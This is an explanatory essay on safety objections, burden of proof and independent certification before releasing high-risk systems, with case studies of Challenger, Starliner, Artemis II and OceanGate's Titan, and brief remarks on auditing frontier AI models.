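# Safety objections and independent certification before the release of high-risk systems

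## What are a safety objection and an independent certification, and where do they fall in a release?

A release is the point at which an organisation puts a new high-risk system into use, such as a spacecraft's launch, a submersible's first dive with passengers, an aircraft's entry into service, or the day a company gives outsiders access to an AI model. The release authority is the person or body that must first decide that the system is safe enough.

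A safety objection is a statement by someone inside the organisation that the release should not go ahead, or not yet, for safety reasons. A certification is a formal finding, by someone other than the builder's own project team, that the system meets a stated standard or is safe enough for its use. The objector usually knows the system better than the certifier does, but works for the people who want to release it and has more to lose by opposing them. A release can go ahead despite an objection or without certification. Engineers objected the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, and the Titan submersible carried passengers without certification until its loss in 2023.

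### The steps of a release

Organisations use different names for the steps, but the order is much the same everywhere: design review, testing, internal safety review, certification, decision. NASA, the US space agency, has written its version down in more detail than most. Its rules for systems engineering (NASA, 2023) give each review a list of entrance criteria and a list of success criteria. Entrance criteria are the work that a team must finish before the review can begin, according to NASA's software engineering handbook. A review is supposed to happen when the work is ready. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, guidance for people who buy equipment for the US military, describes engineering as driven by completed events "as opposed to arbitrary calendar dates". Most projects have a calendar date anyway, and if it arrives before the work is done, an engineer can point to the criteria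 that haven't been met.

The critical design review comes before anyone builds the full-scale system. The designers must show that the design meets its requirements with some margin, or that they hold a waiver (written permission not to meet a particular requirement). They must also list every single-point failure, meaning a part whose failure alone could cause the loss of the system, and explain why they accept it. Reviewers object by submitting written requests for action. The review board reports to the managers who convened it, and the official who approves the next phase and commits the money has the power to hold the project back. NASA (2024), in its rules for managing space flight projects, calls this official the decision authority.

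Testing comes next. Test engineers can object that a test is too gentle, or that a colleague has called a doubtful result a pass. They can normally halt a test that has become dangerous, but a bad result does not automatically stop the release. The project manager usually decides whether to repair the part, repeat the test or accept the result. At the system acceptance review, NASA expects the required tests and analyses to be complete and to indicate that the system will work in its real environment.

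In an internal safety review, people from outside the project assess the remaining risk. At NASA these are the technical authorities, officials for engineering, safety and health whose funding does not come from the project they oversee. Other staff can also object at this point. Under the 2024 rules, a team member could agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent, which went in writing to at least two levels of management above the decision. Someone who takes the second option still counts as a supporter to the release authority, despite having doubts about safety.

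Certification may come from inside or outside the organisation. NASA issues its own certification for flight, while a maker of airliners needs one from a government regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the law forbids use without a certificate, a refusal stops the release for the time being, but if certification is voluntary, the builder can release the system anyway.

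The last step is deciding whether to release the system. At NASA's flight readiness review, participants examine the tests, analyses and audits, and the success criteria include a finding that flight can proceed with acceptable risk. Anyone with standing at the meeting can still object. The release authority can stop the release, and sometimes the people on board can too. For risks to human life, NASA required the formal consent of those who would take the risk, or of their official spokespersons.

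AI models go through a similar sequence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), compares it with the development of a new aeroplane: design, months of expensive production, a prototype that engineers can test, and then public use under continued monitoring. The comparison fails in two ways. A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, so the risk may begin before the release decision. The product also keeps changing after release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model and the software around it.

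### Three powers of a reviewer

Saying that an organisation has a safety reviewer tells you little until you know what happens when the reviewer disagrees. There are three possibilities.

A reviewer with advisory power can write a report, speak at the meeting and put an objection on record. At most, the release authority has to listen. If the reviewer says nothing or is absent, the release goes ahead.

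A reviewer's signature may instead be required, so that silence leaves the decision incomplete. NASA calls this concurrence and defines it as a manager's documented agreement that a proposed course of action is acceptable. Its 2024 rules required concurrence from the technical authorities on decisions about the risk that remains after all precautions. But withholding the signature mostly moves the decision to somebody else. When a NASA technical authority and a project manager disagreed, the dispute went up through successive levels of management, and the head of the agency heard the final appeal. Under the rules, it was preferable to resolve the dispute before the work went ahead, but the manager could "proceed at risk" in the meantime if the next level up knew about it.

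A veto is a refusal that nobody in the organisation can overrule. In practice it nearly always belongs to an outsider, because almost everyone inside an organisation has somebody above them. *Certified Safe* describes the strongest form, approval regulation, in which a firm may not legally sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on safety tests.

Job titles don't reliably show which power a person has. A "chief safety officer" may only advise, while a mid-level engineer can delay a launch for a week if the procedure requires their signature.

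### First, second and third parties

The usual terms for who does the checking come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. It sorts checks by the checker's interest in the product. The builder makes a first-party check. Someone with a user's interest, such as a customer, makes a second-party check. A person or organisation that is independent of the builder and has no user interest makes a third-party check. A consultant who works on the builder's behalf and under its control still counts as first party.

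ISO/IEC reserves the word "certification" for third parties and calls a builder's own statement a declaration. Ordinary usage is looser, and NASA, for example, certifies its own flights. Sources also classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC lists them as second parties because they represent users' interests, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat testing by British and American government institutes as third-party work. For judging a release, the useful test is whether the checker builds or buys the system. A regulator does neither, so it counts as a third party.

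ISO/IEC defines independence narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. It treats impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate term. A laboratory that gets half its income from a builder can therefore be independent of that builder under this definition and still not be impartial.

The parties also differ in what they can see. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company's own assessors have access but also a conflict of interest, including pressure on safety teams to sign off early to meet a launch date, while outside assessors may be free of this conflict but often lack access. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside assessors deep access to confidential information under secure conditions.

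### A written standard or a safety case

A certifier can check whether a system meets each requirement in a standard written beforehand. For aircraft, the regulator and the manufacturer work out tests that together show compliance with the regulations.

The alternative is to judge a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a reasoned argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its four parts are the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which all of this holds. If the evidence is a set of passed tests, the safety case must also explain why those tests are enough. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker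 uses it.

Written rules are public and fairly easy to check, and they treat every builder alike, but they go out of date and give a builder no reason to do more than they require. A safety case can fit a design that no rule-writer foresaw, but it depends on the reviewer's judgement, so a poor one may get through. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to write or review well. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do.

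### Who has to prove what

A release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Either the builder must show that the system is safe before releasing it, or an objector must show that it is unsafe before anyone stops the release. People rarely state which rule applies, but it can determine the outcome on its own.

A company has built a four-seat electric air taxi and plans to carry its first passengers on 1 June. The top half of the form reads:

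- Hazard: one battery cell catches fire and the fire spreads through the pack.
- Planned test: ignite one cell in a full pack. To pass, no spread within 30 minutes.
- Result: none. The test chamber is out of order until 20 June.
- Other evidence: two tests on a single battery module and one computer simulation, all without spread.
- Safety engineer's remark: the cells sit closer together in the full pack than in the module, so fire may spread. No data.

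The bottom half depends on the company's rule.

| | Release unless shown unsafe | Release only if shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| Statement to sign | "We have shown that a pack fire spreads." | "We have shown that a pack fire does not spread." |
| Can anyone sign it? | No | No |
| Decision | Go on 1 June | Stop |
| What would reverse it | The safety engineer produces a fire that spreads | The project produces a full-pack test without spread |

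The facts are the same under both rules, and so is the honest answer to whether anyone can sign. The missing test result counts in favor of release under the left-hand rule but against it under the right-hand rule. The left-hand rule also puts the burden of proof on the safety engineer, who is least able to meet it because they control neither the test chamber nor the budget for repairing it. The right-hand rule gives the project a strong reason to get the chamber repaired.

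Under the right-hand rule, the company loses three weeks for nothing if the taxi is already safe. A determined sceptic can also always think of another test, so the rule needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety cases start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, give the example of requiring that the yearly probability of an AI system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stay below one in ten million. It is unclear whether anyone could measure that probability for an AI model.

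Real forms usually also allow waivers. NASA's flight readiness criteria put the burden on the project, but they allow open items and waivers to remain if reviewers have examined them and the residual risk "is deemed to be acceptable". If the air taxi's form allowed a waiver, someone could write "module tests and simulation sufficient" and the taxi would fly on 1 June even under the stricter rule. Much then depends on who decides whether the risk is acceptable. Deadlines can also shift the burden. According to *Certified Safe*, the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse a new drug, so a drug could go ahead if the reviewer ran out of time, just as it could if the reviewer was satisfied.

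### Why novelty weakens both safeguards

An engineer worried about a part on an established type of aircraft can look up how often it has failed. A new kind of system has no record of failures or of long safe operation, so an objector has to rely on professional judgement. That judgement may be enough if the builder must prove the system safe, but it almost never is if the objector must prove it dangerous.

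Often there is no applicable standard. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors need a meaningful set of standards to audit against, and that the most capable AI systems are, other things being equal, the least understood because they are new. Buhl and colleagues explain that rules for such systems are hard to write because the systems change quickly, serve almost any purpose and lack standard designs, and because nobody understands in detail how they work. Experts therefore have little confidence about which precautions would reliably reduce the risk. A certifier without an applicable standard can decline to certify, borrow a standard meant for something else, or rely on a safety case instead.

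Few outsiders can review a safety case, because most people who understand a new system well enough to find a flaw in the argument work for the company that built it. Buhl and colleagues see this as a reason to make developers write the argument, since they have the information. They also list reviewers' lack of capacity among the problems still to solve. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that developers can fully anticipate the risks of their own systems, and point to groupthink, the habit in close teams of keeping doubts quiet.

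An internal objector therefore matters more than usual when a system is new, because they may be the only person anywhere who has noticed the fault. They are also in a weaker position than usual, with no failure record or written limit to cite against the organisation that pays their salary and wants to go ahead.

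## What happened when engineers objected to a NASA flight?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They had a record of damage from earlier flights, which people who object to a new system often lack, but NASA launched anyway and seven people died. In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. After a dispute over whether the astronauts should return in it, NASA brought the capsule back empty. In 2026, NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II despite a former astronaut's warnings about the heat shield, and all four returned safely.

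### Challenger's booster joints

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealing each joint. When the fuel ignited, the pressure was supposed to force the primary ring tightly into the gap.

A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the booster joint open instead of closing it. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Ray also drafted two memos, which a branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. In the first, Ray warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission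 found no reply to either memo.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in a shuttle booster joint in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. A year later, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the backup O-ring could not be relied on once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Flights continued, and hot gas kept damaging O-rings. In July 1985, NASA put a launch constraint on the joint, which meant that someone had to formally lift or waive the constraint before the shuttle could fly. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row. The two highest levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the paperwork that certified Challenger as ready to fly did not mention the O-rings.

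### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. The Rogers Commission used testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

In the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff said the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood this as a recommendation to delay and suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only "some questions and issues" and chose not to tell Aldrich.

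A second conference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and the launch site. Thiokol's engineers presented about 14 charts, some handwritten. Their main evidence came from a launch in January 1985, the coldest until then, when the O-rings were at about 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in both boosters. In one booster, it had blackened the grease around 110 degrees of the joint's circumference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold hardens the rubber, so the ring takes longer to move into place. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The ring had only a fraction of a second to seal before the joint opened and the backup became unreliable too.

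Someone on the call pointed out a weakness in the evidence, which was that gas had also blown past an O-ring at 75°F, in October 1985. Boisjoly answered that the cold launch had left much more soot, and blacker soot, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. He had been trying since October to get data on how cold rubber springs back. Mulloy could cite two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint.

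Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by keeping to its recommendation.

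Mulloy kept pressing, and is often quoted as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that it was reasonable to point out that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, began by saying that a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were making no progress. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund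 to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers, including Lund, made the decision among themselves.

Thiokol's managers decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first O-ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would be in position to seal if the first didn't. Kilminster read this out at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

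At the launch site, Thiokol's senior representative, Allan McDonald, was still arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They answered that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. Shortly afterwards they telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. Jesse Moore, the NASA official with final authority over the launch, never heard that Thiokol had objected.

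Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, when it was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds later. The Rogers Commission traced the loss to the seals in a joint of the right booster.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening "the roles kind of switched", and Thiokol was trying to prove that the booster would not work. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved this. Five of the joints held in the cold on the morning of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

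### The other objection that morning

Contractors worried about ice as well as the O-rings. Staff had let the water run all night to stop the pipes on the launch pad from freezing, and ice covered much of the tower. Rockwell International, which built the shuttle's orbiter, feared that the engines would fling ice against the orbiter's fragile heat tiles. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe.

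Rockwell's objection became weaker as it was passed on. At the 9 a.m. meeting, a Rockwell vice president said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go-ahead but was not asking NASA to stop. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead.

The Rogers Commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's recommendation was ambiguous. It still called the decision to launch questionable, because NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. It also found that the ice played no part in the accident.

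### Did the managers know what they were risking?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many people went further and concluded that managers had knowingly sacrificed safety to keep to the schedule. The shuttle was supposed to cover much of its own cost by launching commercial satellites, so delays cost money.

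The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed something similar and chose Challenger as a case of misconduct. She changed her mind after working through the archives, which held more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she describes a mistake that developed over nearly ten years, through a process she calls the normalization of deviance.

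Engineers had predicted no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, they treated it as a warning, analysed it, found a local cause and fixed it. They then showed by tests and calculations that the joint could tolerate as much damage as they had seen, and classed the risk as acceptable. The next flights often showed no damage, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, the engineers judged it against the level they had already accepted, and raised the limit again. No single step looked reckless, and Vaughan argues that the damage might have shaken their confidence if it had come all at once or on every flight.

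Vaughan gives two reasons why the belief lasted. Engineers and managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule and follow procedure, and following every rule reassured them that their conclusions were sound. People elsewhere in NASA couldn't see the problem because specialised work in a large organisation is hard to follow from outside. She calls this structural secrecy and thinks it accounts for most of what looked like a cover-up.

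Some of the Commission's evidence supports her. Aldrich testified that Marshall's staff had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system for reporting anomalies never picked it up. Even Boisjoly's charts that night included the reasons he had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures.

Other evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. Ray and his colleagues at Marshall had rejected the joint in writing before the shuttle flew, so at least some people there saw the danger. Aldrich testified that the programme's rules required managers to report critical problems to him. Mulloy thought the rules did not apply, because no launch limit had been broken and Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. Vaughan agrees with Mulloy and maintains that no one broke any rules.

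Normalization explains the years before the launch better than the last half-hour. It accounts for the surprise of Marshall's managers at being told that a familiar joint was suddenly too dangerous. But Thiokol's managers had already accepted their engineers' advice before the private discussion, and they reversed the recommendation during it with hardly any new data. The Commission thought they wanted to please NASA. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of engineering facts, and Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. Both accounts may be partly true, since a manager who wants to please a customer will find it easier to believe that the evidence is inconclusive.

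The disagreement bears on whether the threat of punishment can help prevent unsafe flights. The threat might deter a manager who knowingly risks other people's lives, but Vaughan doubts that it would have done much at NASA, where people believed that they were following the rules and that the shuttle was safe to fly.

### Starliner: NASA brings the capsule home empty

Starliner took off on 5 June 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight planned to last one to two weeks. As it approached the space station, five thrusters shut down and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and mission control got four of them working again, and Starliner docked.

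Three of the thrusters had failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022, Aerospace America reports. Tests before the first flight, in 2019, had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, and its investigators later concluded that it had mischaracterised how severe the danger was, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

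With the astronauts safely on the station, NASA and Boeing spent the summer firing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. They found that heat made a Teflon part swell and block the flow of propellant. Nobody could work out how much firing would bring the problem back. The thrusters had to keep the capsule pointing the right way while it braked to leave orbit, so a failure then could be fatal.

Boeing declared its confidence in the capsule on 2 August. Many people at NASA did not share that confidence, but no one had made a formal objection comparable to Thiokol's. Officials said in mid-August that this was because there was no agreed plan yet to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, said that people had been asked whether they had the data to make a good decision, and that most wanted more work. He was trying to combat what he called "organizational silence". The losses of Challenger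 and of Columbia, the shuttle that broke up in 2003, were on many people's minds.

NASA's leaders decided on 24 August to bring Starliner back without its crew. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reported that officials called the decision unanimous. They said they made it because they could not predict what the thrusters would do. In 1986, the same kind of uncertainty had counted in favour of launching.

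Having an alternative made it easier for NASA to refuse to use Starliner. Wilmore and Williams could stay on the station until a SpaceX capsule took them home. Two other astronauts lost their seats on that flight, and a short trip became a stay of about nine months, but the mission could continue. NASA and the contractor had also swapped roles since Challenger. This time Boeing was confident in its spacecraft, while NASA, which had the final say, had doubts.

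### What the Starliner investigators found

Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September 2024. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said the debate had been tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

NASA's investigators later interviewed 66 people, and their report, released in February 2026, describes an uglier dispute. One person told them "there was yelling in meetings", but may have meant different meetings from the ones Stich had in mind. Some interviewees thought that managers at NASA and Boeing presented data like lobbyists, and one compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund and Boisjoly had said almost the same thing about the Challenger conference 38 years earlier.

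The investigators named three organisational root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract, so it did not know enough about the capsule it was accepting. Boeing's engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. The commercial crew programme had accepted more risk because it wanted both Boeing and SpaceX to succeed as suppliers. SpaceQ (2026) lists further findings, including that leaders at NASA and Boeing seemed dismissive of dissent and that overlapping roles left it unclear who was in charge. Schedule pressure had also worn people down, because the launch was officially less than six months away for 41 of the 60 months before the flight.

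NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category also covers any accident that costs more than $2 million, so the classification does not mean that the flight was as serious as the Challenger accident. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) reported that Jared Isaacman, who became head of NASA in December 2025, put the cost at about a hundred times that threshold. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, argued that an earlier classification would have made it much clearer who should decide how to bring the crew home.

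The report made 61 formal recommendations, according to Michigan Public (2026). Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and NASA had carried out the "appropriate" recommendations. That wording leaves NASA some choice about which ones to carry out. In February 2026, the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown.

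Starliner's flight home without its astronauts supported the general doubt about whether anyone understood the spacecraft well enough, but not the particular fear behind NASA's decision to keep them off. The capsule landed safely, and officials said at the time that nothing had gone wrong that would have prevented a crew's safe return. But one of the capsule's own thrusters had failed on the way down, leaving a single backup to control movement in that direction. The investigators concluded that losing the backup as well would have killed a crew. The failed thruster was of a different design from the ones people had argued about all summer, and in a different part of the spacecraft. The leading theory is that corrosion caused the failure.

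### Artemis II: the heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule returns from the Moon at nearly 35 times the speed of sound. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away gradually, carrying heat with it. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, engineers found that pieces of char had broken off instead of wearing away gradually. In *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), the NASA Office of Inspector General also reported unexpected melting in bolts that connect Orion's two main modules. It said that engineers were considering either a modified shield or a different path through the atmosphere.

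NASA chose to change Orion's entry path. Its engineers attributed the char loss on Artemis I to gas that had built up inside the Avcoat, the heat shield material, and cracked it. On that flight, Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and come in again, and NASA believed the pressure had risen during the skip. For Artemis II, it planned a more gradual "lofted" entry with a less pronounced skip. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Orion programme manager Howard Hu still expected some char to come off, but much less than before.

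The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a heat shield specialist and former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. Camarda was no longer an insider, but says that he had been raising the problem with NASA since 2023. Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) makes several separate arguments:

- The Apollo capsules held their Avcoat in a honeycomb, whose walls stopped cracks from spreading. Orion uses large blocks without one. Camarda says that engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center filed a dissenting opinion against the change and that programme leaders dismissed it.
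- NASA's main analysis tool estimates where a crack might start, using tests on flat samples four to six inches wide. It cannot predict how a crack grows or when a piece breaks off a curved shield 16.5 feet across. Camarda therefore rejects the claim that its results are "conservative".
- The explanation based on the skip is wrong, or at least incomplete. Camarda cites a chart from NASA's own engineering safety centre showing that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces came off in the first four minutes, before the skip could have had its effect. Changing the path would then do little good.
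- Gas passes through the Artemis II shield less easily than through the Artemis I shield, so the new one should crack more. NASA knew about the problem but had already installed the shield, and did not want the delay of replacing it.

On 8 January 2026, three weeks after taking over at NASA, Isaacman held a meeting about the shield at headquarters and invited Camarda and two reporters. In Camarda's bitter account, Isaacman opened by announcing that the decision to fly was final. Camarda says the programme's engineers presented their case but he was not allowed to present his, and that the independent review team and the safety centre did not present their findings. He says he was given one day to read hundreds of pages of technical material. He thought NASA wanted a critic in the room so that it could call the process transparent. He also says the engineers finished with a torch test on the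 structure behind the shield, meant to show that this structure would give the crew some protection if the shield failed.

The complaint about timing is the most serious one, if the account is right. A release authority who has already decided can listen to an objection politely and answer it in detail without being open to changing the decision. But the engineers had by then studied the problem for three years, and an administrator cannot reopen every decision because an expert outside the programme disagrees.

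Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. Divers photographed the heat shield in the water, and engineers inspected it on the recovery ship. NASA (2026) reported that the shield lost much less char than the one on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and behaved as expected from ground tests. Reid Wiseman, the mission's commander, saw "a little bit of char loss" near the edge, as quoted in *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. These early inspections covered only the outside of the shield. NASA planned to X-ray it and cut samples from it over the summer, which could reveal internal cracks.

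Camarda expected the new path to make little difference and the less permeable shield to do worse, but early inspections suggest he was wrong on both points. The flight doesn't weaken his criticism of the analysis tool, because a shield can hold up well even if nobody can calculate why. The safe return is also weak evidence about how large the risk was. Even with a one in twenty chance of losing the crew, which most people would consider far too high, a safe splashdown would still have been the most likely result.

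### What the three cases can and cannot show

NASA launched Challenger despite concerns from two contractors. Roger Boisjoly of Morton Thiokol was worried about the O-rings, and Rocco Petrone of Rockwell was worried about ice on the launch pad. Both contractors lacked data, and both felt that they had to prove the launch unsafe. The O-rings failed and seven people died, while the ice did no harm. Judged only by the outcome, Boisjoly was right and Petrone was too cautious, but the Commission thought that NASA should have taken both more seriously.

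Accident reports can lead readers to overestimate how often overruling an engineer ends in disaster. Suppose managers overrule a hundred objections and five of those flights end in the disaster the objector feared. Investigators will study those five and find a correct warning in each file. Readers may conclude that disaster is the usual result of overruling an engineer, when in this example it happened one time in twenty, which might still be far too often. The other ninety-five objections get little attention, though some may have been just as well founded. Few people would have heard of Leon Ray's memos if Challenger had never flown in the cold.

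Successful objections are also hard to judge because when NASA cancels a launch, nobody can find out whether it would have failed. Starliner is a rare exception, because NASA accepted the doubts about the capsule but still flew it home without a crew.

The evidence is also uneven. Investigators took sworn testimony about Challenger, and Vaughan had a vast archive. Starliner was fully investigated even though nobody was hurt, but large parts of the published report are redacted. The most detailed account of the Artemis II meeting comes from Camarda, who lost the argument, and he says almost all of the independent team's final report is blacked out.

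Three cases are too few to show how often objectors are right, but they can be used to compare how the decisions were made. Moore never learned of Thiokol's objection in 1986. In 2024, NASA's leaders knew about the doubts before they decided, and in 2026, Isaacman invited the critic after deciding. People complained that the burden of proof had been reversed both in 1986, when the launch went ahead, and in 2024, when the doubters got their way, so an objection can succeed even when the burden is reversed. Without the Starliner investigation, the public would have known about that complaint only from the 1986 launch, which ended in disaster.

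## Why did the Titan submersible carry passengers without certification?

The American company OceanGate built the Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. The submersible imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including its pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's chief executive. No authority had made OceanGate get the Titan certified, and Rush had decided against certification.

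Two official investigations traced the loss of the Titan to its hull. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable. Canada also investigated because the Titan's support ship was Canadian, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada published *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* in 2026. Submersibles that go this deep usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, but the Titan's was a carbon fibre cylinder with walls about 13 centimetres thick and a titanium dome at each end. Carbon fibre made it lighter and cheaper to transport, and a cylinder has more room for passengers than a sphere. The first of the two cylinders OceanGate used cracked in 2019, and the second imploded in 2023.

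### David Lochridge's report

David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, was OceanGate's director of marine operations. He inspected the nearly finished Titan in January 2018, when the engineers were about to hand it over to his department. Good Morning America reported that he later testified Rush had asked him to inspect it.

Lochridge could not examine the outside of the cylinder because the company had already sprayed a protective coating on it. But he could see voids and separated layers in the pieces the manufacturer had trimmed off the ends. He asked for a full inspection of the cylinder and of the glued joints between it and the titanium, and wanted to see the results before anyone dived in it. He also asked for test records for the viewport. The viewport's manufacturer had rated it for only about 650 metres and had suggested making another, certified for 4,000 metres. According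 to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, OceanGate declined in order to save money.

Rush met Lochridge and three other employees on 19 January, the day after receiving the report. OceanGate described the meeting in a lawsuit it later brought against Lochridge, which is preserved in the correspondence of the US workplace safety agency, OSHA (2018). According to the company, Lochridge wanted the hull scanned for flaws, and its lead engineer replied that acoustic monitoring and gradually deeper test dives would detect problems better. Rush then asked Lochridge whether he could accept the company's plans. Lochridge said he could not, and that he would not authorise any dive with people aboard until the hull had been scanned. OceanGate said it fired him for taking that position.

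Lochridge evidently thought a crewed dive needed his agreement. Perhaps it formally did, but Rush could replace him with someone more willing to agree.

OceanGate's lawyers argued that Lochridge was not an engineer and had provoked his own dismissal, weeks after the company had helped him get permanent residence in the United States. A government lawyer admitted to "some pause" after reading this version. The scan Lochridge wanted may also have been hard to get. In 2021, a later director of engineering asked several contacts how to test the second hull without damaging it, and none had a method.

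Lochridge was right to worry about the first hull. OceanGate took it to the Bahamas and made 20 dives with people aboard, the deepest to 3,939 metres. In May 2019 someone found a crack in the hull's cylinder, and further inspections revealed more cracks and separated layers. OceanGate stopped using that cylinder before it hurt anyone. Lochridge never inspected the one that imploded, because OceanGate built it after he left.

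### A warning from the industry and a complaint to the government

In March 2018, the crewed submersibles committee of the Marine Technology Society, an industry group, drafted a letter warning Rush that a single accident could ruin the industry's safety record. The committee recommended a programme of prototype tests, reviewed and witnessed by a classification society, a private organisation that sets technical rules for vessels and inspects them for a fee. The U.S. Coast Guard's online evidence library, *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation*, lists the draft as a letter to OceanGate dated 27 March. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports that the Marine Technology Society never sent it, but that the committee's chair told Rush what was in it.

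Lochridge complained to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, on 6 February 2018 and enclosed his report. OSHA took the case under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to retaliate against seamen for reporting safety problems, and passed his concerns to the Coast Guard that month, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*.

In March, OceanGate asked Lochridge to drop his complaint and pay $10,000 in legal costs. In April, he told OSHA that the company was also threatening to accuse him of obtaining his residency by fraud. In June, it served him with the lawsuit, accusing him of breaching his contract by, among other things, discussing confidential information with OSHA. The government's lawyer thought this could count as further retaliation.

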